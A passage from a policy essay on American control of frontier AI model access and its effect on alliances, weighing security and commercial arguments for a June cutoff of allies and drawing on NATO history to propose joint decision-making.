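Allies, unlike nuclear enemies, depend on trust. They exchange war plans, host each other's troops and let American officers work inside their air defenses. Kill switches that let allies threaten America's most valuable machines would make this cooperation harder and give Washington a reason to see its allies as a danger. They would probably do more to break an alliance than to steady it. A smaller, reversible threat would be more believable. For example, if Washington cut off allies' access to AI models for 18 days, they could delay deliveries of chipmaking equipment for as long.

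### The American case for keeping control

American officials have a strong security argument. The Next Web reports that in a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. A model that can do this is a weapon as well as a product, and each foreign organization that holds it is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. It is reasonable to test a new model on American systems and repair them before sharing it, provided that allies get it soon afterward.

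President Trump also makes a commercial argument. He told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially. On this view, American companies took the risks and allies have no claim to the results. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg calls a separate AI system for every country the surest way to stay a generation behind. Washington would rather sell allies American systems, and GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes an official program that assembles packages of AI technology from groups led by American companies.

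Reiners defends Washington against the charge of blackmail, arguing that the June order was a hasty response to a suspected flaw, using the only legal tool available. Reiners adds that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could have done so without shutting down its own companies' services. That is plausible, but a hospital in Lyon would still lose the model, whether the order was coercive or just hasty.

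Security concerns also don't explain the form of the ban well. It cut off allied defenders, American users and Anthropic's own staff over a flaw that, by Anthropic's account, gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. When the administration relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China in 2025, it reasoned that a shortage would only send customers to Huawei. The same reasoning applies to European customers who can download Qwen.

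### Reasons to think the alliance will hold

The cutoff hurt the United States as well as its allies, which is a good reason to expect any repeat to be short. American users lost the models too, and the companies need foreign revenue. Allies did not break with Washington in response. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the controls on Fable were still in place. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with American AI where they could and "build around what we can't".

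NATO has survived worse disputes. In 1984, Schmidt listed France's departure from the military command and the Vietnam War among the crises NATO had withstood. He recalled that the United States had changed the alliance's nuclear strategy on its own in 1962, and that the Europeans took until 1967 to agree. But the alliance then had one enemy that threatened all its members, and the United States could not contain that enemy without Europe. Today the United States is less worried about Russia than the Europeans are, and an overwhelming lead in AI could further reduce its need for European allies.

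No American official appears to have linked access to models with the promise to defend allies. A rival would be making a large leap if it took the June ban as a sign that the United States would not fight for Germany, but each public quarrel could make that conclusion more plausible.

Schmidt thought the deeper problem was that "dependency does corrupt", and that it corrupts the dominant partner as well as the dependent ones. He proposed that the partners make decisions jointly. An AI counterpart to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group could warn governments before their AI access was cut off and agree in advance which allied hospitals, power companies and cyber defenders would keep access.
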